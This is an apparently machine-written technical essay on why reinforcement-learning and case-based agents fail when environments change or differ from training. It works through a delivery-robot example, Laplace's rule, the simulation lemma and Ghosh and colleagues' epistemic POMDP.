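# When Past Experience Misleads an Agent: Learning and Acting in Changing or Uncertain Environments

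## What an agent learns from experience and when that is a sound guide

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions, and is judged by their results over time. The environment is everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) gives as examples a program that sets the green phases at a road junction and one that recommends films to users of a video service. More recent examples are language-model systems that write software or operate web pages on someone's behalf. Many agents learn from experience, working out what to do from the results of their earlier actions rather than being told the right action for every situation. This helps only if the next situation resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter. Usually it does,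 but sometimes the environment has changed, the agent has never met the situation before, or it learned the wrong lesson. Relying on what has long worked can then lead it to make a mistake.

For example, a delivery robot can reach its customer by crossing a bridge or taking a long road. The bridge trip is worth 10 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, while the long road is always worth 6. The robot has to choose a route before it can see the bridge. It has taken the bridge route 100 times, and the bridge was open every time.

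### Policies, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Its standard description of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states the environment can be in, the actions available to the agent, the transition probabilities P and the rewards R. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for doing so.

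For the robot, "at the depot" is a state and "take the bridge" is an action. That action completes the delivery if the bridge is open, which has probability p, so its expected reward is 10p. The long road brings 6, so the bridge is the better choice when p is above 0.6. The robot does not know p and can only estimate it from its 100 trips.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If the day of the week affects whether the bridge is open, the state has to include the day, or the model is wrong.

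A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it has observed. "From the depot, always take the bridge" is a policy. Since rewards may arrive long after the action that earned them, researchers compare policies by their value, which is the total reward a policy can expect to collect from a given state, with later reward counting for less:

V^π(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

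Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on, while γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, as 9 if it comes one step later and as 8.1 after two. A state can have a high value even if it brings no reward itself. For example, charging the battery earns the robot nothing, but the robot can't make deliveries without it. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state. Reinforcement learning algorithms are procedures for finding an optimal policy, or something close to one, when the agent starts out without knowing P and R.

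### Where the experience sits

An agent can store experience in several forms. The simplest is a value estimate, one number per route, which the agent shifts part of the way toward each new reward. If the estimate for the bridge is 8, the trip yields 10 and the agent closes a tenth of the gap, the new estimate is 8.2. A table of these numbers works for small problems, but backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a table. Agents for large problems therefore use a neural network and store experience in its weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts. Padakandla separates these "model-free" methods, which learn values or a policy directly, from "model-based" methods, which first estimate P and R. A model-based robot would keep an estimate of p and plan with it.

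The form in which a robot stores what it has learned affects how easily errors can be corrected. A robot with a model can correct p and recompute every plan that uses the bridge. A robot with only value estimates has to relearn each affected estimate through further trips. In a network, no single weight represents the bridge, so an engineer cannot simply delete the outdated part.

Agents can also keep the past cases themselves, as in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI rooted in observations of how people reason. *The Case for Case-Based Transfer Learning* (Klenk, Aha and Molineaux, 2011) describes the cycle: the system retrieves a stored case that resembles the new problem, reuses the old solution, adapting it as needed, revises the result based on how it performed, and retains the new problem and its solution as another case. One program discussed in the paper solves school physics problems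 from worked examples. For a problem about an alien who throws a rock upward on an asteroid, it retrieves the worked solution for an astronaut who throws a baseball on an airless planet, and carries over the step that sets the ball's speed to zero at the top of its flight. Language-model agents that keep notes or scripts from earlier tasks follow much the same routine.

### The argument for relying on experience

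Step by step, the case for doing again what worked before has four premises:

1. The process that produced the past outcomes still governs the present ones.
2. The past cases cover the present one.
3. The agent learned what makes the action work, and not an accident that accompanied it.
4. The agent applies the lesson only where it holds, and revises it otherwise.

If all four premises hold, repeating the successful action will probably work. Later sections test these premises. The easiest way to see what each one requires is to consider how it could fail.

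Researchers usually build premise 1 into the mathematics. Padakandla lists it as a formal assumption of standard reinforcement learning, that P and R do not vary over time. An environment that meets this condition is called stationary. The proofs that the standard algorithms arrive at the optimal values depend on stationarity, because the algorithms in effect average over many noisy samples. Real bridges close, for repairs or permanently, and the robot may not be told. An average of samples from before and after the closure may then describe neither state of the bridge. Klenk and colleagues point to a similar assumption in traditional machine learning generally, that the task and domain are the same in the problems a system learns from and those it later faces.

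Premise 2 can fail even in a world that never changes. Suppose the bridge has always closed at night. A robot that made its 100 trips by day has no failures on record, but also no information about its first night delivery. Any agent with a large problem will meet some cases that are not in its record, as a backgammon program does when it reaches new positions, so "cover" has to mean that the record holds cases similar enough to the present one.

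Premise 3 concerns the respect in which a new case must be near enough to the old ones. Suppose the bridge keeper comes on duty at eight, when the café next to the depot also puts out its tables. On all 100 trips the tables were out and the bridge was open. "Take the bridge when the tables are out" therefore fits the record as well as "take the bridge when the keeper is on duty", and more trips of the same sort will never show which rule is right. The keeper's day off will, because the tables will be out but the keeper will be away. In the physics example, the old step carries over because anything thrown straight up has zero speed at the top, so a program that had tied the step to baseballs would have failed on the rock.

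Leake and Wilson (1999) draw a related distinction between two regularities that case-based systems depend on. Problem-distribution regularity means that new problems resemble the stored ones, and problem-solution regularity means that problems that count as similar have similar solutions. Neither is guaranteed, and both may stop holding when a system's users, tasks or surroundings change over time. Premise 1 therefore has a certain priority, because when it fails, the record can stop covering the present and its lessons can stop being right at the same time.

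Premise 4 is needed because an agent can learn a correct lesson from a relevant record and still apply it in the wrong place. Klenk and colleagues give the example of a coin, which can be treated as a single point with mass when it falls off a building but not when it spins on a table, where its size and shape matter. Similarly, the robot may rely on its hundred successes and set off for the bridge without checking its message queue, which already contains a notice of roadworks.

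The old action can still be right even if a premise is false. If the bridge is now open on only 70 days in 100, premise 1 is false, but the bridge is still worth 7 on average, compared with 6 for the road. The robot has lost its reason for trusting the old record, but whether it does worse by relying on it depends on what its other options are worth.

### Laplace's rule and the next trip

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a classical estimate of how likely the robot is to succeed on trip 101. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the rule's history. After r successes in m trials, the rule puts the probability of another success at (r + 1)/(m + 2). For 100 successes in 100 trips, that is 101/102, or about 0.99. The bridge is then worth about 9.90 on average, well above the long road's 6.

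The rule needs two assumptions. One is that each trial succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. The other is that before the first trial every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Given some value of p, 100 open trips in a row have probability p¹⁰⁰. After those trips, then, each possible value of p carries a weight proportional to p¹⁰⁰, and the probability that trip 101 succeeds is the average of p under those weights. With both integrals running from 0 to 1:

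∫p¹⁰¹ dp / ∫p¹⁰⁰ dp = (1/102) / (1/101) = 101/102

Zabell regards the equal starting weights as the rule's critical weakness. They imply, for instance, that the chance of an open bridge before any trip is exactly 1/2. At that chance the bridge is worth 5, less than the road, so a robot that always took the route with the best estimate would never try the bridge and never learn how often it is open. Learning agents therefore have to explore, that is, try some actions that do not currently look best. After 100 trips, however, the starting weights hardly matter. Even with eight imaginary closures added to the record before the first trip, the rule still gives 101/110, about 0.92.

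The assumption that p is constant is more serious. It is premise 1 in mathematical form, and it can mislead however many trips the agent makes. Statisticians use a more general version, exchangeability, which means that the order of the results does not affect their probability. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, describes exchangeability as a natural way to formalise the idea that the past resembles the future. Suppose the bridge was open on 90 trips out of 100. The rule gives 91/102, about 0.89, whether the ten closures were scattered over the whole period or were the ten most recent trips. Most people would suspect after ten closures in a row that the bridge had shut for good, but the rule's estimate cannot reflect this because it ignores order.

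The Victorian logician John Venn objected to the rule, as Zabell recounts, with examples in which past successes make another success less likely. A similar case would be a bridge that its operator closes for inspection after every hundredth crossing. After 100 crossings, the robot has an excellent reason to take the road instead. The operator's routine has not changed, but the robot wrongly expects the bridge to be open because its description of the state leaves out the count of crossings.

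Even if p is constant, the record is much weaker evidence about the long run than about the next trip. A formula that Zabell derives from the same assumptions gives a probability of 101/201, or about one half, that the bridge will be open on all of the next 100 trips.

In his sunrise example, Laplace counted 5,000 years of history as 1,826,213 days and put the odds of another sunrise at 1,826,214 to one. Later writers ridiculed him for it, but Zabell points out that Laplace immediately added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates days and seasons. The calculation uses only the number of past repetitions. A robot with access to the keeper's hours and the engineers' repair plan could improve on the 101/102 estimate on most days, and on the day of the repairs it could avoid the bridge even though the count alone gives odds of 101 to 1 in its favour.

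That kind of knowledge also comes from experience, and experience alone cannot justify premise 1. Hume argued in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748) that every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, so using experience to prove this assumption is circular. He added that he was quite satisfied on the point as an agent, but as a philosopher he wanted to learn the foundation of the inference.

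## How a new situation can differ from the past, and what the difference costs

Suppose the delivery robot finds the bridge closed on trip 101. This may be its first night delivery, and the bridge has always closed at night. The environment has not changed, but the robot's record does not cover this situation. Alternatively, the robot may have arrived in daylight on the first day of a permanent closure. In that case the environment has changed, even though the situation looked like a hundred earlier ones. The two cases are easy to confuse because researchers call both distribution shift, which means any difference between the situations an agent learned from and those in which it now acts.

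The two cases call for different treatment of the record. After the failed night trip, all 100 entries are still correct, and the robot only has to add one about nights. After the closure, the old entries are misleading, and a longer record does more harm. A robot that keeps using Laplace's rule needs 67 failed trips before its estimate drops below 0.6 and it switches to the long road. With only ten recorded successes, it would switch after seven failures.

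Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, draw the same distinction for agents that adapt through their history while their weights stay fixed. They note that an agent can generalise well to new tasks and still fail when a task changes halfway through. Many tests do not separate the two abilities. If the tester changes the task only between attempts and describes the new task each time, the test mainly measures generalisation. If the tester changes the task midway but also wipes the agent's history, the test measures how fast the agent can learn from scratch. The agent has to work out which records still hold only when its history includes records from both before and after the change, as it does for a robot whose log runs straight through the closure.

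### What changes, and how

Padakandla models a changing environment as a sequence of contexts, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. Changepoints are the times when one context replaces another. With no changepoints, the model is an ordinary MDP. At the other extreme, every step is a changepoint. The states and actions stay the same throughout, which leaves out some common kinds of change, so Run and Ding also count changes in what the agent can observe and in what its actions do.

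| What changes | Bridge example | What happens to the old record |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A new camera shows the red barrier light as grey | The bridge works as before, but the robot misjudges which situation it is in |
| Transition probabilities | Repairs close the bridge on half of all days | The same action now leads to the customer half as often |
| Rewards | The operator introduces a toll of 5 | The route still works, but is worth 5 instead of 10, less than the road |
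| Actions or interfaces | After a software update, the old "bridge" command leads to a maintenance ramp | The command no longer means what it meant in the record |
| Other agents | Rival robots discover the bridge and crowd it | The record describes how the rivals used to behave |

To the robot, a change in other agents looks like a change in transitions or rewards. It still belongs in its own row because other agents, unlike rust or floods, may be responding to the robot.

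Changes can also be sudden, gradual or recurring. A ship may hit the bridge and close it overnight, rust may force a few more closures each year, or spring floods may close the bridge every April. The traffic at Padakandla's road junction combines several patterns because it varies with the time of day and with special events in the city.

Finally, the operator may announce a change, for example with a notice of roadworks in the message queue, or leave the robot to discover it. The robot might not notice the toll if the operator bills the robot's owner at the end of the month, because every crossing until then would look like a success.

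These distinctions affect what a good test result means. An agent that copes with an announced change of reward may have shown only that it can read notices, so Run and Ding want every test to state what changes, in what pattern, and how visibly. They also point out that simple rules for using the record can look better than they are. An agent that keeps only recent entries will do well after a permanent closure, but by the next April it will have forgotten the floods. Keeping every entry preserves the record of the floods but makes the agent slow to give up on a bridge that is gone.

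### Hidden variables and the definition of change

Whether an environment has changed can depend on how one describes it. Suppose the bridge closes whenever it rains upstream, where the robot cannot see, and it rains there on half of all days. To the robot, the chance that the bridge is open switches between 1 and 0. If an engineer adds the upstream weather to the state, the rules stay fixed, because the bridge is always open in dry weather and closed in rain, and the weather follows fixed probabilities. The engineer has described the changing environment as a larger stationary one, part of which is hidden from the robot.

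This trick can always produce a rule that never changes, because one can add the date to the state, as in "open before 3 May, closed from then on". But dates don't repeat, so the robot's record then has no past cases that cover its present state. The argument for relying on experience requires such cases as well as a stable process, so it still does not apply.

Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that the same ambiguity affects even very simple tasks. A bandit is a task with actions and rewards but no states, like a row of slot machines. Researchers usually call a bandit non-stationary if its reward distribution changes over time. In a bandit with two actions, suppose the first pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, while a fair coin flip at every step sets the second's chance of paying 1 to either 0 or 1. The second action's reward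 distribution keeps changing if the coin's result counts as part of the situation, but if it is left out, the chance of a payout is a steady 0.5. Both descriptions are valid, and no agent could tell by playing which one is true.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the definition should depend only on what an agent could experience. They call a bandit stationary if the probabilities of the rewards depend on which actions the agent takes and not on when it takes them. They prove that two bandits get the same label if no agent could tell them apart. They also prove that a bandit is stationary exactly when no agent could distinguish it from one whose rewards are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not matter. The bandit with the coin is therefore stationary.

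Under this definition, whether the bridge task is stationary depends on whether the weather persists. If each day's weather is independent of the day before, the task is stationary. The bridge is worth 5 on average, so the robot should always take the road for 6, and studying the order of past closures would gain it nothing. If each day instead repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9, the task is non-stationary because the order is informative. The bridge is then worth 9 after an open day and 1 after a closed one, so a robot that hears every evening whether the bridge was open can earn 9 on half the days and 6 on the rest, or 7.5 on average.

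Mathematicians who study random processes would also call the persistent weather stationary, because its probabilities are the same from any starting date. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) notes this difference between the two fields' definitions, so much of the dispute is about terminology. It is more useful for the robot to know whether the timing of past results helps to predict the next one.

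The choice of description also affects how researchers score agents. Dynamic regret is the reward an agent loses compared with always using the policy that is best at that moment. With independent weather, someone who could see upstream would earn 8 a day on average. A robot that always takes the road therefore has a dynamic regret of 2 a day indefinitely, although no robot without that view could do better. Liu and colleagues find a similar gap in their example, where the benchmark earns 0.9 per step and the best possible agent earns 0.8. A large dynamic regret can mean that the agent learned badly, or only that the benchmark uses information the agent could never have had.

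### Chance, missing knowledge and missing possibilities

An engineer can add the weather to the state only after thinking of it, which is one reason to separate three kinds of uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance. If a keeper raises a bridge for ships at random, on one in ten of a robot's trips, and the robot knows this, more trips will not help it predict whether the bridge will be up on the next one. Epistemic uncertainty is due to missing knowledge. A robot that does not know whether the keeper raises the bridge on one trip in ten or three in ten can find out by making more trips. Knightian uncertainty concerns possibilities for which the agent has no probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty". For example, the city might replace the bridge with a ferry whose crew refuses to carry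 robots. The robot cannot estimate how likely that is from a log of bridge crossings, and its model may not even include ferries.

Authors classify uncertainty differently. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) adds a category called ambiguity, in which the agent does not know which of several known distributions applies, as when someone draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. It uses "Knightian" only for cases where the agent does not know how far to trust its own starting beliefs. Other authors use the word for events that nobody has thought of. An agent that knows the bridge may close, but not how likely that is, can at least compare its routes with the bridge open and with it closed. It cannot make such a comparison for a ferry it has never thought of.

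One kind of uncertainty can also become another. Once the first ferry has turned the robot away, the robot can add ferries to its model and start counting refusals. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King use the example of the wheel. Before the wheel existed, nobody could have given a probability for its invention without already having the idea.

### Does machine learning leave out the unforeseen?

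In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out unforeseen possibilities. Reinforcement learning usually looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, and an expectation is defined only over outcomes that have probabilities. The Markov decision process (MDP) fixes the possible states in advance, and the usual theory assumes that the agent will act in the same environment it trained in.

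Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in many ways, but Lehman and colleagues contend that each way relies on the designer to anticipate new situations. Meta-learning, for instance, trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. But the designer chooses the range of tasks, so by the end of training the agent may only need to recognise which familiar type of task it faces. Robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for disturbances, but the designer must specify their type and maximum size in advance, so adding random delays to the robot's simulated bridge would not prepare it for the ferry.

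Optimisation can make an agent more fragile. An aircraft with just enough fuel for its route does slightly better on ordinary flights than one that carries a reserve. A training process that includes only ordinary flights would therefore favour dropping the reserve, even though the pilot needs it when something unexpected happens.

Their example of a mushroom eater shows why generalisation may not be enough. A neural network has learned to separate edible from deadly mushrooms by cap size and thickness. If a new species has measurements similar to those of edible ones, the network may well class it as food. A sensible forager would leave it alone, because eating it could be fatal and skipping it means only a missed meal. A separate novelty detector could flag the species as new, but the agent would still need to know what to do about it.

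Lehman and colleagues use biological evolution to show that this sort of robustness is possible. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, though nothing had specifically prepared them for their new surroundings. Evolution keeps producing varied organisms, and unforeseen events remove those that cannot cope. This is some evidence that a process can yield robust agents without a list of future dangers. But the example comes from a survivor, and we rarely hear about species that arrived and died out. Evolution can also withstand far greater losses than the owner of a single robot can.

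Some economists would reject a separate category for uncertainty that can't be given probabilities. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues respond by asking how a caveman with no concept of a computer could estimate the year in which someone would invent the graphics processor. An agent can always be forced to give a number, but the dispute is over whether that number deserves any trust.

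#### The reply from broad training

A more practical reply is that the training data of a large model, which covers much of the world's text and images, already includes something close to almost everything. Lehman and colleagues agree that broad data and generalisation help large models handle many ordinary situations, but they base their case on the failures that remain. They list several, including jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), invented references, and models' long-standing difficulty with ARC, a puzzle test designed to give little advantage to skills practised in training.

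The ARC evidence was already weakening when the paper appeared in January 2025. Lehman and colleagues note that the test had stumped language models until recently, and they cite a 2024 report by François Chollet, the test's designer, that OpenAI's o3 model had achieved a breakthrough score. The mushroom example is also weaker against a language model than against a small classifier. A model that has read foraging advice can decline an unknown species without any estimate of how likely it is to be poisonous. Broad training can teach caution about unfamiliar things in general, and Lehman and colleagues allow that models may learn something from texts about unforeseeable events, though they leave open how much.

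Broad training does not guarantee that an agent will handle new situations well. A test can include only tasks that its writers thought of, so even a perfect score gives only indirect evidence of how the agent would handle events that nobody has thought of.

#### The reply from a broad prior

A Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a starting probability, called the prior, and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the strongest guarantees for these agents require the true environment, or a sufficiently exact model of it, to be on the list. If neither is on the list, the agent can become confident of something false.

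An agent can consider every computable environment, roughly those a computer program could simulate, and still be misled by bad starting weights. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed, has a prior over all such environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI stick to an arbitrary policy as long as the policy's expected future reward does not fall too close to zero. With this prior, AIXI strongly believes that any departure from the policy will bring it zero reward forever. A robot with such a belief about the long road would never take that road, and so would never collect the evidence that could correct the belief.

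*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that exploration can ease this problem, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. But exploration is risky where a single wrong step can't be undone. Aryal and colleagues also argue that, in practice, no list of hypotheses a real computer could handle will contain an exact description of the real world, because the world includes the agent itself and other systems at least as complex.

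Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, which leaves part of the agent's belief unassigned. Researchers have sometimes interpreted this unassigned part as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that total ignorance is an equally natural interpretation, and they study ways to calculate values under it. So even the theory with the broadest prior may need a way to represent ignorance.

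#### Models that include part of the problem

A few formal models include some Knightian uncertainty. Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that can hold several hypotheses without giving them weights and chooses the action with the best worst case. In the bridge example, someone must first include both "open" and "closed" in the set of hypotheses. The bridge then has a worst case of 0 and the road has 6, so the robot takes the road. In a small test problem, the agent had a lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents.

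Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study an agent that can reach states missing from its initial list. The agent adds each new state to the list and sets its starting value to the average value of the states already there. They prove that, in the long run, the agent learns about as efficiently as leading methods that are given all the states from the start.

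The proof relies on some favorable conditions. The set of actions never grows. The agent returns to its starting point after every episode, so it can't get permanently stuck in a newly discovered state. And with high probability, no unknown state is better than the average known one, which Zhu and colleagues call the homeland condition. The model fits a robot that finds an unmapped street quite well, but not a robot carried out to sea by a flood.

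Lehman and colleagues therefore seem right that the usual guarantees cover only the situations the designer listed, though "leave out" is too strong for the field as a whole. How often agents fail in other situations has to be measured, and broad training has already made some of the failures Lehman and colleagues cite less common.

### The simulation lemma

If we can say how far the new environment departs from the old one, we can calculate the largest loss the difference can cause. This result is called the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration. When only the transition probabilities change, their proof goes as follows.

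Suppose the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the discount factor is γ, and the agent follows the same fixed policy in both environments. Suppose also that, from every state, the old and new probabilities of the next state differ by at most d in total variation, so moving a share d of the probability is enough to turn one distribution into the other. For example, a new 1% chance of an accident gives d = 0.01.

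The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state:

V_old(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P_old(s′ | s) V_old(s′)

V_new(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P_new(s′ | s) V_new(s′)

1. Subtract the second line from the first. The rewards cancel.

2. Add and subtract γ Σ P_new(s′ | s) V_old(s′), which splits the difference into two parts:

   V_old(s) − V_new(s) = γ Σ [P_old(s′ | s) − P_new(s′ | s)] V_old(s′) + γ Σ P_new(s′ | s) [V_old(s′) − V_new(s′)]

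3. The first part is the effect of landing in different states. All values lie between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). At worst, the change moves a share d of the probability from a state with the highest possible value to one with value 0. This part is therefore at most γd/(1 − γ).

4. The second part is the difference in value that remains from the next step onward. Let D be the largest difference, in either direction, at any state. An average of differences cannot exceed the largest one, so this part is at most γD.

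5. Together, D ≤ γd/(1 − γ) + γD. Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

   D ≤ γd/(1 − γ)²

Now suppose the robot crosses the bridge once per step and earns 1 for each crossing. The bridge develops a weak plank, and each crossing now has a 1% chance of dropping the robot into the river, after which it earns nothing. Before the change, the value was 1/(1 − γ). Afterwards, the value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.99γV, so V = 1/(1 − 0.99γ).

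| Discount factor γ | Old value | New value | Loss | Limit from the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 909 | 9,990 |

The plank is equally weak in every row, but the robot loses about 8% of its value with γ = 0.9, about half with γ = 0.99, and about 91% with γ = 0.999.

### Why long tasks magnify small changes

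The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, which is 10 in the first row of the table and 1,000 in the last. It appears twice in the lemma because a longer task gives the robot more chances to fall and makes it lose more future reward with each fall.

The same happens without discounting. The weak plank reduces the robot's expected reward by about 4% over 10 crossings and about 37% over 100. If a task counts only when every step succeeds, a 99% success rate per step gives a 90% chance of finishing 10 steps and a 37% chance of finishing 100. Lehman and colleagues mention this compounding as a problem for agents that chain many calls to a language model, because the whole chain can fail even when each call is fairly reliable.

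The last row of the table also shows a weakness in the lemma. Its limit of 9,990 is almost ten times what the robot had to lose. Step 5 charges for a new error at every step, as if a robot already in the river could fall in again. Lobel and Parr avoid this double counting by tracking how much probability the two environments still share. After t steps that is at least (1 − d)^t. With unchanged rewards, this gives a limit of

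1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d))

which is exactly the loss from the weak plank. No other change with the same d can cost a fixed policy more.

Many changes of the same size do far less harm. If the robot climbs out after missing one reward, then at γ = 0.99 its value falls only from 100 to about 99. A change in reward is also milder: if every reward drops by 0.01 and the transitions stay the same, the loss is 0.01/(1 − γ), or 1 out of 100. In a long task, a small change can lead to a large loss when its consequences persist, so an engineer judging how dangerous a change is should ask whether the agent can recover from it.

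The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but measuring the loss from failing to adapt requires comparing the old policy with the best policy in the new environment. Lobel and Parr show that an agent that keeps the policy that was best in the old environment loses at most twice the limit above, because the old policy may now be worth less and another policy may be worth more.

The loss due to the robot's mistake can be much smaller than the total loss. Suppose the long road is safe and gives a reward of 0.6 per step, the same proportion of the bridge's reward as before. At γ = 0.9, the road is worth 6 and the damaged bridge is worth 9.17, so the robot should keep crossing. At γ = 0.99, the road is worth 60 and the bridge 50.3, so it should switch. If it doesn't switch, it loses 9.7 by taking the wrong route. The other 40 points of the loss are due to the plank, and no change of route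 would recover them.

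## Why agents that master their training fail in unseen situations

An agent can fail in a new situation even when nothing in its environment has changed. Researchers usually test for this by training the agent on some levels of a game and then scoring it on other levels of the same game. Many agents that play their training levels almost perfectly do much worse on the new ones. One reason is that the agent acts as if it knew the new level as well as the old ones. Another is that it may rely on a shortcut, a regularity that predicts success in training but does not cause it.

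### The robot zookeeper

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem of ignorance with a robot that has to feed the otters in a zoo. The robot can find the otters by looking through the windows of all the habitats, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or by reading a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where they are. It trains in a limited number of zoos and learns to read all of their maps without error. The map then works better than the windows in every training zoo, so a standard learning method learns to use the map.

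Each new zoo has a new map, and the robot will misread some of them. If it reads 80% of new maps correctly, it finds the otters in 80 out of 100 new zoos, while a robot that looks through the windows finds them in 95. The training record doesn't show this advantage, because looking through the windows was the worse choice in every training zoo. With enough training zoos, the robot would learn to read any map. Until then, looking through the windows is the better policy for new zoos.

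The new zoos are the same kind as the old ones, and the map contains all the information the robot needs, so its only problem is that it has seen too few maps. A program that sorts pictures into categories has the same problem, but it gets one attempt per picture, so it should give the answer it rates most likely, however unsure it is. An agent that acts over many steps can also look around, try something else or turn back, and whether it should do so depends on how unsure it is.

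### The same wrong guess twenty times

Ghosh and colleagues then built a task that differs from ordinary picture sorting only in that the agent has to guess again for the same picture after a wrong answer. The agent sees a picture from FashionMNIST, a standard collection of clothing images in ten categories, and has to name the category. It loses one point for each wrong answer, and the episode ends when it answers correctly or has made 20 guesses.

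Researchers trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, on a guessing task with 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or kept repeating the same wrong answer. Poor exploration could not explain this, because the training data included every possible guess for every picture. The agent repeated itself because a DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, and its estimates depended only on the picture, which did not change after a wrong guess.

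Two simple variants did better on new pictures, although all three agents scored the same in training. One guesses at random after a first error. The other works by elimination, trying categories from most to least likely. Suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures. The DQN loses 20 points on each of the others, or 2 points per picture on average. Guessing at random after the first error reduces the average loss to about 0.9. Elimination reduces it to 0.5, even if the agent tries the nine remaining categories in random order.

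### The epistemic POMDP

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues use one to describe what an agent faces after training. They call it the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. They construct it as follows:

1. Start with a prior over possible environments and update it on the training data D. The result, P(M | D), is the probability that M is the true environment. In the clothing task, each M is a different way of assigning categories to the new pictures.
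2. At the start of each episode, draw one environment M from this distribution.
3. Let the agent act in M until the episode ends. The agent sees the ordinary state, such as the picture, but not which M it is in.

If the prior is right, the average score of a policy π in this constructed problem equals its expected score in the real test:

expected test reward of π = Σ P(M | D) × (reward of π in M)

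An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In a POMDP, the best policy usually needs memory, because earlier results in the episode are evidence about the hidden part of the state. Elimination works because a failed guess rules out every M in which that guess was correct.

The best policy for an agent without memory is often random. Ghosh and colleagues show that in the clothing task without a time limit, such an agent should choose each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. For two categories with chances of 90% and 10%, the square roots are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the agent should guess the likelier one 75% of the time. It then makes an average of 0.6 wrong guesses per picture, compared with 0.1 for an agent that remembers its failures. An agent that always guesses the likelier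 category guesses wrong forever on one picture in ten.

### Why being right in nearly every environment is not enough

Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in almost every environment the agent could be in can still be worse than acting at random. In their proof, the agent can "stay", which always gives a reward of 0, or "switch", which gives a reward of 1 per step in environment A and −c per step in environment B. Suppose A has a probability of 99% and c is 199. Always switching is optimal in A, so it has a 99% chance of being the optimal policy. But its average reward per step is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin at every step averages −0.5, and one that always stays averages 0.

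An agent with memory can do far better than any of these by switching once and continuing only if that is rewarded. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless stream of 1s is worth 100, so this policy is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 199, or about 97. "Always switch" is worth −100. The two policies act identically in A, so no amount of training in A would show which is better.

The best policy can even consist of actions that are not optimal in any of the possible environments. Suppose the delivery robot can choose between two bridges, only one of which is open, and it cannot tell which. The open bridge is worth 10 and the closed one 0, so choosing a bridge is worth 5 on average, while the long road is worth 6. Someone who knew which bridge was open would never take the road, but it is the robot's best choice. An engineer who trained one policy for each case and then combined the two would never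 get a policy that takes the road.

Making the agent a little random everywhere, as many training methods do, does not help either. Imagine a maze with ten forks in a row, whose exit is reached either by always turning left or by always turning right. Randomness is useful only at the first fork, where the agent does not know which direction is correct. An agent without memory should pick a direction at random there and then keep to it, which succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also takes a wrong turn at each later fork with a probability of 10%, it succeeds on only 19%. If it chooses at random at every fork, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

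### An ensemble that disagrees where it is ignorant

Nobody can calculate P(M | D) for a complex video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies, each on a different random subset of the training levels. All four policies learn whatever the levels make clear, so where the policies disagree, the levels don't contain enough information to determine the right action.

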